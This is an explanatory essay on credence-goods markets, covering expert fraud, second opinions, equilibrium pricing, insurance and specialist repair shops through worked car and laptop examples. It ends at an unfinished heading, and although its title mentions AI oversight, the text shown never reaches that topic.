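# Second opinions in expert markets: equilibrium models, experiments and the case of AI oversight

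## Expert markets in which the customer cannot judge the advice

A credence good is a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, often even after the purchase. Examples are medical treatment, car and computer repair, legal work, financial advice and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city. In these markets the person who diagnoses the problem usually also sells the remedy, and so may profit from exaggerating the problem. One defence is to get a second opinion from another expert before agreeing to buy. How well this works depends on what, if anything, keeps experts honest when the customer sees only one.

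*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) gives the example of a car whose cooler leaks. Either the gasket has worn out and a new one will stop the leak, or the cooler is broken and the garage has to replace it. The owner cannot tell which, even after the garage fits a new cooler and the leak stops, because a new cooler stops the leak in both cases.

Most purchases are easier to judge than expert advice. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can assess by inspecting them beforehand, from experience goods, which they can assess only by using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes and wine, respectively, as examples. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which buyers may be unable to assess even after using them.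 Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, points out that new brake shoes work equally well whether the old ones were faulty or the mechanic changed them too early. A bad outcome can also mislead the customer. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected it.

Customers' ignorance would cause little trouble if they could buy the diagnosis from one firm and the repair from another. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, stress that Darby and Karni's original 1973 argument also relied on the saving from doing both jobs together. Once a mechanic has the transmission open, it is cheaper to repair it on the spot than to close it up and start again elsewhere. Darby and Karni concluded that competing firms would go on prescribing too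 much, although the customer's freedom to leave would limit the fraud. The more a firm prescribes, the likelier the customer is to go elsewhere, so the firm increases its fraud until that risk cancels the extra profit.

The argument was largely verbal, and the formal models that followed reached conflicting conclusions. Some predicted fraud and others did not. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) builds a single model to identify which assumptions explain the difference. It also cites evidence that the concern is justified, including a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative. This gap is what one would expect if knowledge protects patients from unnecessary surgery, though doctors' families may also be healthier than average.

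### Three kinds of fraud

In the model, a customer has either a minor or a major problem, and knows only the probability *h* that it is major. The minor repair costs the expert *c* and fixes only the minor problem. The major repair costs the expert more, *C*, and fixes either problem. The expert charges *p* for the minor repair and *P* for the major one. A solved problem is worth *v* to the customer, and an unsolved one is worth nothing. Each visit to an expert costs the customer *d*, in time, trouble and a diagnosis fee. The diagnosis always shows the expert which problem the customer has.

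Suppose a new gasket for the leaking car costs the garage 100 and a new cooler 400, including parts and labour. A broken cooler causes four leaks in ten, a working car is worth 1,000 to its owner, and a visit costs 20.

| | The car needs a gasket | The car needs a cooler |
|---|---|---|
| The garage fits a gasket | The leak stops | The leak continues (undertreatment) |
| The garage fits a cooler | The leak stops (overtreatment) | The leak stops |

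The customer is satisfied in three of the four cells. In the fourth, the leak continues, and only then does the customer learn both what the car needed and what repair it got.

Undertreatment is a repair too small to solve the problem, so almost all the money spent on it is wasted. Overtreatment is an unnecessary major repair, which here wastes 300. Overcharging is billing for a major repair after doing a minor one, such as fitting a gasket and charging for a cooler. It does not appear in the table because it affects only the bill. It moves money from the customer to the garage and wastes nothing, at least until customers who fear it begin to put off repairs. Overtreatment and overcharging both start when the garage recommends the major repair though the minor one would do. This lie is called overstatement, whatever the garage then does.

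Which frauds are possible depends on what the customer can see and enforce. Under *liability*, the expert must solve the problem once paid, so the expert cannot undertreat. Under *verifiability*, the customer can see, and if necessary prove, which repair the expert performed, so the expert cannot overcharge. Customers who ask a mechanic for the old part, for example, are trying to make the repair verifiable.

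Suppose a garage is liable if a repair fails, but the owner cannot check the work. If the garage finds a worn gasket but says the cooler needs replacing, it can charge for a cooler whichever part it fits. Fitting the gasket saves it 300, so it overcharges and has no reason to overtreat. If the owner can check the work, the garage has to install the cooler to bill for it, so overtreatment is a danger only where overcharging is impossible. If the owner can check the work but has no claim when a repair fails, the garage may also undertreat.

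With neither protection, every garage fits a gasket and bills for the more expensive repair on its list. Customers foresee this, and competition pushes the price down to 100, the cost of a gasket repair. Four in ten cars still leak afterwards, but owners come anyway because a six-in-ten chance of a working car is worth 600 to them. If nine in ten coolers were broken, the chance of a working car would be worth only 100, less than the combined cost of 120 for the gasket and the visit, so the market would disappear.

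### Prices that remove the motive to lie

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody gains by changing only their own. It describes where behaviour can settle once people understand each other's motives, though the outcome may be bad for all of them. In an honest equilibrium, every expert recommends the repair that the customer needs.

The experts in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model first post prices, which they cannot change later. Customers compare the prices and either stay at home or pick an expert, who gives them a diagnosis and a recommendation. The model has an honest equilibrium, with no waste, under three conditions. Customers must all have the same *h* and the same *v*. They must accept treatment from the first expert who gives them a recommendation, an assumption known as *commitment*. At least one of liability and verifiability must also hold.

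None of this requires experts to have scruples (beyond a tie-break, discussed below) or customers to understand cars. But customers must know what each repair costs the garage, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves call a very strong assumption. Customers subtract that cost from the price to get the markup on each repair, and they infer from the markups what the garage will recommend.

Under verifiability without liability, the customer can see which repair was done, but the garage is not obliged to fix the problem. In this example, a gasket costs the garage 100 and a cooler costs it 400. If it charges 150 for a gasket and 500 for a cooler, its markups are 50 and 100, so it replaces the cooler in every car. If it charges 200 and 450, its markups are 100 and 50, so it fits only gaskets, even in cars that need a cooler. If it charges 150 and 450, both markups are 50 and it has no motive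 to lie.

A profit-seeking garage would choose equal markups because they bring it more profit. If it charges 150 and 500, customers know that they will pay 500 for a cooler whatever is wrong, and the garage earns 100 per car. If it charges 380 and 680 instead, both markups are 280, so customers can trust the diagnosis. They still pay 500 on average (0.6 × 380 + 0.4 × 680), but the garage now earns 280 per car. The additional 180 is what it used to spend, on average, on coolers that nobody needed (0.6 × 300). The garage bore that cost itself because customers could tell from the prices that it would sell them a cooler whether or not they needed one.

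A garage with no rivals would raise both markups to 760 and leave its customers no better off than if they had not come. Two or more garages would undercut each other until markups fell to zero and prices to 100 and 400, with the diagnosis fee covering the expert's time. Service is honest in both cases, and competition affects only how the gains are split between garages and customers.

The weakness of equal markups is that they leave the expert indifferent. A garage earns the same whatever it recommends, so Dulleck and Kerschbamer have to assume that an indifferent expert recommends what the customer needs and that everyone knows this. A slight distaste for cheating would be enough to make the expert do so. That distaste is less reliable when diagnosis takes effort that the customer cannot observe, because the garage earns as much from a guess as from a careful inspection.

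Garages often bill a standard number of hours for each job at a uniform hourly rate, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer take as possible evidence of equal markups. This interpretation best fits a busy garage. In Emons's model, experts have limited capacity, and when it is scarce they charge prices that yield the same profit per unit of capacity, so a long job is no more attractive than several short ones. But a mechanic with an empty afternoon loses nothing by stretching one hour's work into four, so an hourly rate rewards overtreatment. Similarly, a taxi driver who takes a detour gives up considerable income from other fares at rush hour but almost none at a quiet time.

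Taxi passengers have both protections because the meter records the distance and they pay on arrival. The only remaining risk is overtreatment, in which the driver takes a roundabout route. A markup on the smaller service that is at least as large as the markup on the larger one is enough to prevent it. A fixed starting charge helps by making several short trips more attractive to the driver than one long one.

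Equal markups fail when liability holds without verifiability. Suppose garages charge 100 for a gasket and 400 for a cooler, and the owner cannot see which one they fit. A garage that fits a gasket and bills for a cooler makes 300. Customers expect this, so they look only at the higher price, and a garage gains nothing by listing a lower one. Garages therefore charge a flat price for stopping the leak. Under competition, this price equals the average cost of an honest repair, *c* + *h*(*C* − *c*), or 100 + 0.4 × 300 = 220.

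At a flat price of 220, the garage makes 120 on each worn gasket and loses 180 on each broken cooler, so it breaks even over many cars. It cannot overcharge because there is no higher price. Fitting an unnecessary cooler would cost it an extra 300 and bring in no more money, and liability prevents it from leaving a broken cooler in place. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare this with American health maintenance organizations, which treat their members for a fixed fee. Patients complain that these organizations withhold expensive treatment, which is the kind of fraud to expect under a flat price when liability is weak.

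Liability is often weak. A bad repair may hold for months. A warranty long enough to catch it also covers breakdowns that the mechanic did not cause, and gives the owner less reason to take care of the car. In medicine, some treatments fail through bad luck, and no court can measure pain. Verifiability is also limited. A replaced part left in the boot proves little to an owner who cannot tell an oil filter from an air filter, and a patient under anaesthetic cannot see what the surgeon does.

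An expert with market power can also exploit differences among customers. In one version of the model, a monopolist sells an honest diagnosis to customers whose problem is probably minor. It sells the major repair at a low price, without an honest diagnosis, to customers whose problem is probably major, so some of them buy a repair they do not need. Price competition removes this distortion, so differences among customers threaten the benchmark less than customers' ability to leave does.

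### What changes when the customer can leave

The commitment assumption stands for cases where a second diagnosis would cost too much to be worth having. It fits surgery, or a broken part deep inside a gearbox, where finding the fault is most of the work. It fits a prescription badly, since the patient can take the same symptoms to another doctor. A model that allows second opinions drops this assumption, and the effect depends on which of the other protections is in place.

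Second opinions change nothing where repairs are verifiable. Competing garages already charge 100 and 400 and recommend honestly, so an owner who paid another 20 to visit a second garage would get the same recommendation at the same price. Second opinions matter where experts are liable but customers cannot see the work. Honesty then depends on the flat price, under which owners with worn gaskets pay 220 for a job that costs 100, and garages cannot sustain this subsidy once customers can shop around at little cost. The possibility of a second visit also means that a garage that lies may lose the sale, but every customer who makes that visit pays for another diagnosis of the same car.

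Suppose garages charge 150 for a gasket and 400 for a cooler, and owners may leave after hearing the recommendation. At these prices, garages cannot always be honest in equilibrium. If they never lied, no owner would pay for a second visit, and any garage could then overcharge without risk of losing the customer.

The two sides can instead settle on mixed strategies, in which each chooses between actions with fixed probabilities. Mixing is optimal only when the actions have the same expected payoff. A garage that finds a worn gasket is sure to earn 50 if it admits this. If it claims that the cooler is broken, it earns 300 when the owner accepts and nothing when the owner leaves, so it is indifferent between honesty and lying when one in six of the owners who hear the claim accept it. Owners must also be indifferent between accepting and paying for another visit, which requires garages to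 lie often enough to make the visit worth its cost.

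## Why searching at fixed prices reduces overstatement but cannot end it

Changing the numbers in the example would not make the garages stay honest. If all experts were honest, customers would have no reason to check, and experts whom nobody checks would lie. Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, models search with this logic and finds no honest equilibrium if a second visit costs anything at all. Liu and Moriya (2025), in *Search in Credence Goods Markets*, call this result puzzling and suggest a way to avoid it, in which customers who shop around for an expert they like catch some lies by accident.

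Second opinions can still restrain experts in Wolinsky's setting, through mixed-strategy equilibria. In *Insurance in a Market for Credence Goods* (2002; journal version 2005), Sülzle and Wambach simplify Wolinsky's model, with doctors as the experts, and work out how much lying and checking to expect.

Experts in this model cannot choose their prices, which fits medicine in many countries, where lobbyists and governments negotiate fees centrally. Experts must fix the customer's problem (liability), but customers cannot check which treatment they received (no verifiability). The expected fraud is therefore overcharging, which means billing for a more expensive treatment than the one provided. The repair is valuable enough that every customer eventually buys it.

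As an example, suppose a customer's laptop will not start. Half the time the circuit board has failed, and replacing it costs the repair shop 100. Otherwise a connector has come loose, and refitting it costs the shop 20. The manufacturer makes all its licensed shops charge 140 for a board and 80 for a connector. Each visit to a shop takes time and trouble that the customer values at 6.

A shop that finds a loose connector makes 60 if it admits this. If it says the board has failed, refits the connector and bills for a new board, it makes 120. This extra profit depends on the customer not seeing the work. A shop that had to fit a new board to bill for one would make only 40, so it would do better to be honest. Shops have no reason to understate the fault, since calling a failed board a loose connector would commit them to doing a job that costs 100 for a price of 80.

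### When a second opinion is worth its cost

Let *x* be the share of loose connectors that shops pass off as failed boards. Of 200 customers, 100 have a failed board and hear "board". Another 100*x* have a loose connector and hear "board". A customer who hears "board" therefore has a loose connector with probability *x*/(1 + *x*).

Going to another shop helps only if the problem really is the connector and the next shop admits it, which it does with probability 1 − *x*. The customer then saves 60, the difference between the two prices. Customers are indifferent between accepting and leaving when the expected saving equals the cost of the visit:

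*x*/(1 + *x*) × (1 − *x*) × 60 = 6

In the notation used earlier, with *h* for the probability of a major problem, *P* and *p* for the two prices and *d* for the cost of a visit, the condition is:

(1 − *h*)*x* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*x*) × (1 − *x*) × (*P* − *p*) = *d*

In the example, two values of *x* satisfy the condition, about 13% and about 77%. When shops overstate 13% of loose connectors, a customer who is told "board" has only an 11.5% chance of having a loose connector, but if the connector is loose, the next shop will say so 87% of the time. When shops overstate 77%, the chance of a loose connector is 43.5%, but the next shop will report it only 23% of the time. In both cases, the customer has a 10% chance of having a loose connector and being told so by the next shop, and 10% of 60 is 6.

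There are two solutions because a second opinion is useless both when shops never lie, since the first answer was true, and when they always lie, since the next shop will repeat the first one's answer. The expected saving from a second opinion peaks at about 10.3, when shops overstate 41% of loose connectors. When they overstate between 13% and 77%, the saving exceeds 6 and every customer who hears "board" should leave. Outside that range, every customer should accept.

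Sülzle and Wambach assume that patients accept whatever the second doctor tells them. Accepting the second opinion is also sensible in the example. A customer who has heard "board" twice is more likely to have a failed board than one who has heard it once, so a third opinion is worth less than the second. It would cost 6, but it is worth about 0.9 when shops overstate 13% of the time and 5.1 when they overstate 77% of the time.

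### When a lie pays

A shop earns 60 for certain if it is honest. If it lies, it earns 120 when the customer accepts and nothing otherwise. Shops are therefore indifferent between honesty and lying when customers with loose connectors accept the false diagnosis half the time.

These customers include some who have already been to another shop, heard the same lie and left. Let *r* be the share of first-time visitors who leave on hearing "board". For every 100 customers with a loose connector on their first visit, another 100*xr* are on their second, and they will accept anything. With *c* for the cost of the minor repair, the shops' condition is:

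(1 − *r* + *xr*) / (1 + *xr*) × (*P* − *c*) = *p* − *c*

In the example this gives *r* = 1/(2 − *x*). First-time visitors who hear "board" leave 53% of the time if shops overstate 13% of loose connectors, and 81% of the time if shops overstate 77%. The second figure is higher because more overstatement leads to more second visits. Customers on their second visit make up 6% of those with loose connectors in the first case and 39% in the second. The more of them there are, the more often first-time visitors must leave to keep the overall acceptance rate at one half.

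The shops must also be unable to tell the two groups apart. If a shop knew that a customer had already heard "board" elsewhere, it would know that a second "board" would convince the customer, and it would lie every time. The second opinion would then be worthless, so a customer in this model should not mention the first diagnosis.

These rates can arise without anyone choosing at random. Sülzle and Wambach point out that the outcome is the same if a fixed share of patients always reject the first serious diagnosis and the rest never do. Such a split could occur if visits are a greater burden for some patients than for others, so that only those with enough free time seek a second opinion.

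In a mixed equilibrium, the customer's payoffs determine how often shops lie, and the shop's payoffs determine how often customers leave. Making honesty more profitable can therefore increase lying. Suppose the manufacturer raises the price of refitting a connector from 80 to 90, so that an honest shop makes 70 instead of 60. Customers now save only 50 by finding an honest shop, so lies must be more common for checking to be worth 6, and the lower of the two rates of overstatement rises from 13% to 17%. At a price of 110, the saving is only 30 and a second opinion is never worth more than about 5.1, so nobody checks and every shop overstates every time. To stop the lying, the manufacturer would do better to set one price, say 110, for both repairs.

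### Three equilibria from one set of prices

Besides the two mixed equilibria, there is one in which every shop always says "board" and every customer accepts. Nobody gains by acting differently, because a customer who left would hear "board" again and a shop that admitted to a loose connector would make 60 instead of 120. This equilibrium exists at any search cost, and it is also the outcome when customers can't get a second opinion. Search reduces overstatement in the sense that both mixed equilibria involve less lying. If a visit costs more than about 10.3, a second opinion is never worth getting, and universal overstatement is the only equilibrium.

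The table gives all three equilibria for a visit that costs 6 and for one that costs 3. The last column includes the cost of the visits.

| Cost of a visit | Loose connectors that shops overstate | First-time visitors who leave on hearing "board" | Customers with a loose connector who end up paying for a board | Average total cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13% | 53% | 7% | 119.9 |
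| 6 | 77% | 81% | 63% | 139.1 |
| 6 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 146.0 |
| 3 | 6% | 51% | 3% | 114.7 |
| 3 | 89% | 90% | 81% | 139.8 |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 143.0 |

If every shop were honest and customers made only one visit, their average cost would be 116 when a visit costs 6. In the equilibrium with the least lying, the average is only about 4 higher because shops know more than customers. About half of that difference is overpayment, and the rest is the cost of checking.

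Sülzle and Wambach find that, of the three equilibria, the one with universal overstatement has the highest total welfare. Overcharging wastes nothing in their model. The only waste is repeated diagnosis, which doesn't happen when every customer accepts the first one. In the laptop example, second visits cost an average of 1.8 per customer in the equilibrium with 13% overstatement and 4.3 in the one with 77%.

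The arithmetic is right, but this ranking is a weak guide to policy. It assumes that people keep buying repairs however often shops cheat them. It also would not hold if the lie led to needless work, because each good board that a shop threw away would waste 80, far more than a second visit costs.

### How cheaper search can go with more lying

Cheaper visits send more customers for second opinions as long as the shops' behaviour stays the same. When a visit costs 3 instead of 6, checking pays at any rate of overstatement between 6% and 89%, a wider range than before. One might expect the extra checking to make shops honest.

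But shops react too, and in a mixed equilibrium customers must again be indifferent to seeking a second opinion, so it must be worth only 3. Its value can fall because the first diagnosis is more likely to be true, in which case overstatement drops from 13% to 6%, or because the second shop is more likely to repeat the lie, in which case overstatement rises from 77% to 89%. Shops can lie that often because 45% of customers with loose connectors are now on their second visit. Customers in the high-overstatement equilibrium are slightly worse off, at 139.8 instead of 139.1, although each visit costs half as much.

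How serious this is depends on which equilibrium a market is likely to reach, and Sülzle and Wambach give no argument for choosing among them. One way to choose is to ask what happens after a small disturbance, assuming customers quickly notice how often shops lie and shops adjust slowly.

When a visit costs 6, an overstatement rate of 77% is unstable. If it rises to 80%, checking is no longer worthwhile, so customers accept, lying becomes more profitable, and the market moves towards universal overstatement. If it falls to 74%, everyone checks and lying loses money, so the rate keeps falling. A rate of 13% is stable, because a small rise makes everyone check, which pushes the rate back down, and a small fall makes everyone accept, which pushes it back up.

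On this reasoning, 77% is a tipping point, and no market would stay there for long. Cheaper search then looks much better. An honest-leaning market settles at 6% overstatement instead of 13%. The perverse result, the rise from 77% to 89%, is a rise in the tipping point, which means the market can recover from a worse start.

The argument assumes that customers adjust faster than shops. If shops adjust just as fast, a burst of lying can lead to more lying, because it sends more customers to a second shop, where they will accept any recommendation. Customers may also be slow to learn how common lying is, since they rarely find out whether they were lied to themselves. Cheaper search has not always helped in the laboratory either. *Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) found that it led to more second opinions but no less overtreatment. If every shop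 lies at the start, none has a reason to stop, whatever the cost of search.

### When insurance pays part of the bill

Sülzle and Wambach built their model to study insurance. Many health insurers make patients pay a fixed share of each bill, called the coinsurance rate. A common argument for raising it is that patients who pay more will watch their doctors more closely.

Insurance reduces what a patient can gain from a second opinion but not the time and discomfort it involves. If patients pay half of each bill, finding an honest doctor saves them only half the price difference. In the customer's condition for searching, this has the same effect as dividing the search cost by the coinsurance rate. A search cost of 6 then discourages a half-insured customer as much as a search cost of 12 would discourage an uninsured one.

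Suppose laptop owners had such insurance and paid 70% of each bill. The two mixed equilibria would then have overstatement rates of 23% and 63%, compared with 13% and 77% when owners pay the full bill. If owners paid less than about 58%, a second opinion would never be worth its cost, and every shop would overstate every time.

Raising the patient's share therefore has the same two possible effects as cheaper search. Sülzle and Wambach find that it can lead to less fraud and fewer second opinions, or to more of both. If the tipping-point argument is right, the favourable outcome is more likely, and the usual argument for coinsurance partly holds. A higher share can also have no effect, because universal overstatement remains an equilibrium whatever patients pay.

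Even the first step, that patients who pay more are keener to seek a second opinion, can fail if patients dislike risk. Sülzle and Wambach give an example in which a cure is worth 100 to the patient, the bill is either 90 or 50, the patient pays 80% of it and each visit costs 5. Accepting the expensive diagnosis leaves the patient with 23. Seeking a second opinion is a gamble that yields 50 if the second doctor recommends the cheaper treatment, which happens 24% of the time, and 18 if the second doctor agrees with the first.

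With the assumed degree of risk aversion, this patient is indifferent. If the patient's share of the bill rises slightly, the bad outcome, which leaves the patient with the least money, hurts more than before, so accepting becomes the better choice. Sülzle and Wambach hold the insurance premium fixed, although it would probably fall as patients paid more of the bill.

### Why the minor repair must carry a markup

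Both mixed equilibria depend on the profit of 60 that a shop makes by refitting a connector honestly. Customers in effect pay for honesty through this markup. If the price of the job fell to its cost of 20, a shop would earn nothing by being honest and would gain by lying whenever it had any chance of a sale.

Competition need not remove this markup. In *Competition in Markets for Credence Goods*, Wolinsky (1994) found that the cheaper services still sell above cost under intense competition, and that the resulting equilibrium does not give customers the best deal possible, even allowing for what they cannot know. Dulleck and Kerschbamer class his model among those in which the customer and expert bargain over the price after the diagnosis.

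Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the overcharging equilibrium, which they trace to a 1987 paper by Carolyn Pitchik and Andrew Schotter, breaks down if experts can choose their prices freely and post them in advance. A rival can undercut the 60 markup on connector repairs. It can also price its boards so high that no customer would buy one there, which shows customers that it has nothing to gain by lying about connectors. Wolinsky (1993) found that such competition splits the market into specialists. To preserve the overcharging equilibrium, Dulleck and Kerschbamer have to assume a legal rule that confines the price of the major repair to a narrow range, and they call such a rule unrealistic. The fixed-price model therefore applies best where a regulator, an insurer or a manufacturer sets the whole price list.

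### Search or reputation

Searching costs many customers too much for any of this to help them. Someone whose car has broken down on a motorway, for example, will not have it towed to two garages. Wolinsky (1993) therefore compared search with experts' concern for their reputation. He concluded that search is more likely to discipline experts when finding one and getting a diagnosis costs little, and that reputation is more likely to do so when it costs a lot.

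The working-paper version of the article, Wolinsky (1991), links this to how experts charge. Where diagnosis is cheap and accurate, they tend to give binding estimates in advance, which customers can compare. Otherwise they tend to bill after the work, and customers rely on reputation. Accuracy matters because comparing estimates helps only if the differences between them are informative. Wolinsky found that when experts make honest mistakes, each customer's search also raises prices for the others. *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets* (Baumann and Rasch, 2024) shows that experts may lie more when diagnoses improve.

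Reputation has difficulty keeping experts honest in these markets because a customer with a working laptop has no evidence that the shop lied. A second opinion can supply that evidence. *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets* (Fong, Liu and Meng, 2018) studies experts who hope to stay in business for many periods. Customers with only one expert can keep that expert honest only by sometimes refusing treatment, but where there are several experts, second opinions keep them honest more efficiently.

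In the model in the *Online Appendix* to Fong, Liu and Meng (2021), there is only one treatment and a minor problem is better left alone, so an expert who admits that a problem is minor earns nothing that period. If experts had no future customers to consider, they would recommend the treatment to everyone. But recommendations become public at the end of each period. An expert who recommended treatment for a minor problem loses all future customers if a second expert told the same customer the truth.

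As in the fixed-price model, experts lie some of the time and customers check some of the time, but here lower search costs make experts more honest. As the search cost approaches zero, so does the rate of lying, provided that experts care enough about future business. This condition is needed because the price falls with the search cost, leaving experts less future profit to lose. But lies also become easier to catch, because the next expert is more likely to be honest.

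This clear answer depends partly on which equilibrium Fong and colleagues examine. Their customers' indifference condition has the same form as the laptop owners' condition, and it also has a low and a high solution. Fong and colleagues take the low one because they look for the equilibrium that is best for customers.

In the laptop example, customers reject half of all lies in both mixed equilibria, because that rate keeps shops indifferent between lying and telling the truth. When shops overstate 13% of loose connectors, an honest shop contradicts 87% of the rejected lies, which exposes 44% of all lies. When shops overstate 77%, only 11% of lies are exposed. Publishing second opinions would therefore threaten a dishonest shop's reputation far more in a market that is already mostly honest.

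## How competition over prices splits experts into specialists

Suppose the laptop manufacturer stops fixing prices and lets each shop post its own before customers choose where to go. As before, a repair costs the shop 20 or 100 with equal odds, shops are liable, and customers cannot see the work, but a visit now costs the customer 10. If customers had to accept the first diagnosis, competition would lead every shop to charge a flat price of 60, the average cost of an honest repair. Each customer would pay 70 including the visit, and no shop could gain by lying.

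At the flat price of 60, a shop makes 40 on each connector repair and loses 40 on each board repair. Once customers can leave, a rival can take the connector repairs and leave the board repairs to other shops. Suppose it charges 45 for a connector and 200 for a board. Nobody will pay it 200, because a flat-price shop will replace the board for 60 plus the cost of another visit, so the rival sells only connector repairs. A customer who tries the rival first pays 10 for the visit, then either 45 for a connector repair or 70 for a second visit and a flat-price repair. The average total is 67.5, which is less than the 70 a customer pays by going straight to a flat-price shop.

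The flat-price shops now get only failed boards and lose 40 on each one until they raise their price to 100. Other shops copy the rival, and competition pushes the price of a connector down to 20. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call the rival's tactic cream skimming. It leads to the equilibrium that Wolinsky found in 1993, in which some experts sell only the minor repair and others only the major one. Every customer starts at a connector shop, and those with failed boards move on to a board shop.

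| | Total cost under a flat price | Total cost under specialization |
|---|---|---|
| Loose connector | 70 | 30 |
| Failed board | 70 | 120 |
| Average | 70 | 75 |

The extra 5 is the cost of diagnosing half the laptops twice. Shops break even in both cases, so customers pay all of it. Each customer does better by trying the connector shop first, but when they all do, shops can no longer offer the price that left customers better off. Customers also lose a kind of insurance, since the bill now depends on the fault. The customers in the model don't mind risk, but customers who do would lose more than 5.

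Nobody lies in this equilibrium. A connector shop that called a loose connector a failed board would lose the sale. Board shops tell every customer that the board has failed, which is true only because everyone who reaches them has already been to a connector shop. Specialization requires more diagnosis than the best fixed-price equilibrium, in which shops overstate 13% of loose connectors. If each visit costs 6, second visits cost an average of 3 per customer under specialization, compared with 1.8 in the fixed-price equilibrium.

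### When the flat price survives

In the earlier notation, the flat price is *F* = *c* + *h*(*C* − *c*). A customer who goes straight to a flat-price shop pays *d* + *F*. One who first tries a rival charging *p* for the minor repair expects to pay

*d* + (1 − *h*)*p* + *h*(*F* + *d*)

The second amount is smaller if *p* is below *F* − *hd*/(1 − *h*), which is 50 in the example. The rival must also cover its cost *c*. It can do both only if

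*d* < (1 − *h*)(*C* − *c*)

The flat price therefore fails when a visit costs less than the probability of a minor problem times the difference in cost between the two repairs. In the example, the threshold is 0.5 × 80 = 40, well above the visit cost of 10. If nine laptops in ten had failed boards, the threshold would be only 8 and the flat price would hold, because there would be too few easy cases to make serving only those profitable.

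Near the threshold, cheaper visits can leave customers much worse off. When a visit costs 41, the flat price holds and customers pay 101 in all. If the cost falls to 39, the market splits and they pay an average of 118.5. Customers are not as well off as they were at 41 until the cost falls to about 27.

This comparison assumes that a shop must repair any laptop it has diagnosed. In Wolinsky's model, experts can turn customers away after the diagnosis. A shop charging a flat 60 would then refuse every failed board, so the lowest flat price that covers both faults is 100, and customers would pay 110 including the visit. Under specialization they pay 75, which is 35 less. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the threshold for this case as (1 − *h*)(*C* − *c*)/*h*, or 80 in the example. Whether the split is wasteful depends on whether shops could have been made to repair every laptop they diagnosed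 at the flat price of 60.

### Why a flat-price shop cannot undo the split

A new shop that charged a flat price of 62 would lose money. Customers who went straight there would pay 72, less than the average of 75 they pay under the split. But they would pay only 56 on average if they went to a connector shop first and to the new shop only if turned away. The new shop would therefore get only failed boards and lose 38 on each.

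The new shop would have to charge no more than 30 for customers to come straight to it. The general limit is *c* + *hd*/(1 − *h*), which covers the average cost of a repair only when *d* is high enough for the original flat price to have survived. When *d* is lower, a flat-price shop cannot keep its customers or win them back.

Another entrant might offer both repairs at cost, 20 and 100, to save customers the second trip, but customers would not believe its diagnosis. A customer told that the board had failed would pay the entrant 100 rather than spend 110 at a board shop, so the entrant could refit the connector and charge for a board repair. Customers could trust the entrant only if it charged more than 110 for a board repair, and then those who needed one would go to a board shop. Both this problem and the split into specialists disappear if customers can see which repair they got.

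Wolinsky's example of specialization is car repair, where backyard garages do minor jobs and certified dealers do everything. Some owners, presumably those with time to spare, try the backyard garage first. The example fits the model only loosely, because the model's shops that do every job never see an easy case, while real dealers see plenty. Dulleck and Kerschbamer offer it only as an illustration.

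Wolinsky's specialists differ in the level of repair they sell, which his working paper, Wolinsky (1991), calls vertical specialization. Both kinds of shop diagnose the fault and do repairs. Firms that only diagnose or only sell appear in other models.

### Taking the diagnosis to a discounter

A customer who has learned what is wrong can buy the remedy from a cheaper seller. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2007), in *Experts vs. discounters*, study experts who compete with discounters, who supply whatever customers ask for and give no advice, like a chain store selling computers or a backyard garage that fits a battery on request. An expert's diagnosis takes effort that customers cannot observe. Unlike in Wolinsky's market, customers can see which product they get and can prove it if the product fails.

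Suppose diagnosing a laptop costs an expert 10 in effort, and each visit to a seller costs the customer 10. If the first repair fails, going without the laptop until the next repair costs the customer 150.

An expert could skip the diagnosis and recommend either a connector every time or a board every time. A promise to compensate customers when the repair fails removes the first temptation but not the second, because a new board always works. The only remedy for the second is to make connectors more profitable than boards. An expert who diagnoses every laptop spends 10 on each and finds a loose connector in half of them, so a connector must earn 20 more than a board. In general, the required difference is *k*/(1 − *h*), where *k* is the cost of diagnosis.

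Experts cannot credibly promise to sell below cost, so they charge 100 for a board and 40 for a connector, and pay 40 in compensation if a connector repair fails. The markup on connectors already covers the cost of diagnosis, and competition removes any separate fee. Dulleck and Kerschbamer offer this as a reason experts in many markets diagnose for free.

These prices keep the expert honest, but the customer now has a reason to leave. A discounter will refit the connector for 20, so a customer who is told that the connector only needs refitting can save 20 on the repair by spending 10 on another visit. When customers who need only the cheap repair leave, the expert loses the only sales that cover the cost of diagnosis. In Wolinsky's market, by contrast, customers leave when they are told they need the expensive repair.

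Experts keep giving honest advice only if a visit costs at least *k*/(1 − *h*), which is 20 in the example. When a visit costs 10, experts can stop diagnosing and leave the market to discounters. Customers then pay 110, including the visit, to replace the board without knowing what is wrong. With a proper diagnosis, they would pay 80 on average. Nobody has lied to these customers, but half of them replace a board that still works.

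For some combinations of costs, including this one, experts can keep their customers by making their advice less reliable. Suppose they skip the diagnosis for one laptop in three and recommend a connector. A customer who is told "connector" then has a one-in-four chance of having a failed board. Staying with the expert gives the customer a one-in-four chance of 40 in compensation, worth 10 on average, and saves the 10 that another visit would cost. These benefits equal the markup of 20, so the customer stays. The average total cost is 105, slightly better than 110 but much worse than 80. The experts undertreat some customers because a fully informed customer would leave.

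Many car and computer repairers deal with the problem by charging for the diagnosis and waiving the fee if the customer has the repair done there, so customers no longer save money by taking the advice elsewhere. But the fee also tempts repairers to skip the diagnosis, recommend the expensive repair, and say that the part will take weeks to arrive. The customer then goes elsewhere, and the repairer keeps the fee for a diagnosis it never made.

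Manufacturers can also protect expert advice by refusing to supply discounters. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a monopolist would sometimes do this even when it wastes money, sending customers to an expert when they would do better to try the cheap product and replace it if it failed.

### Selling first opinions or second opinions

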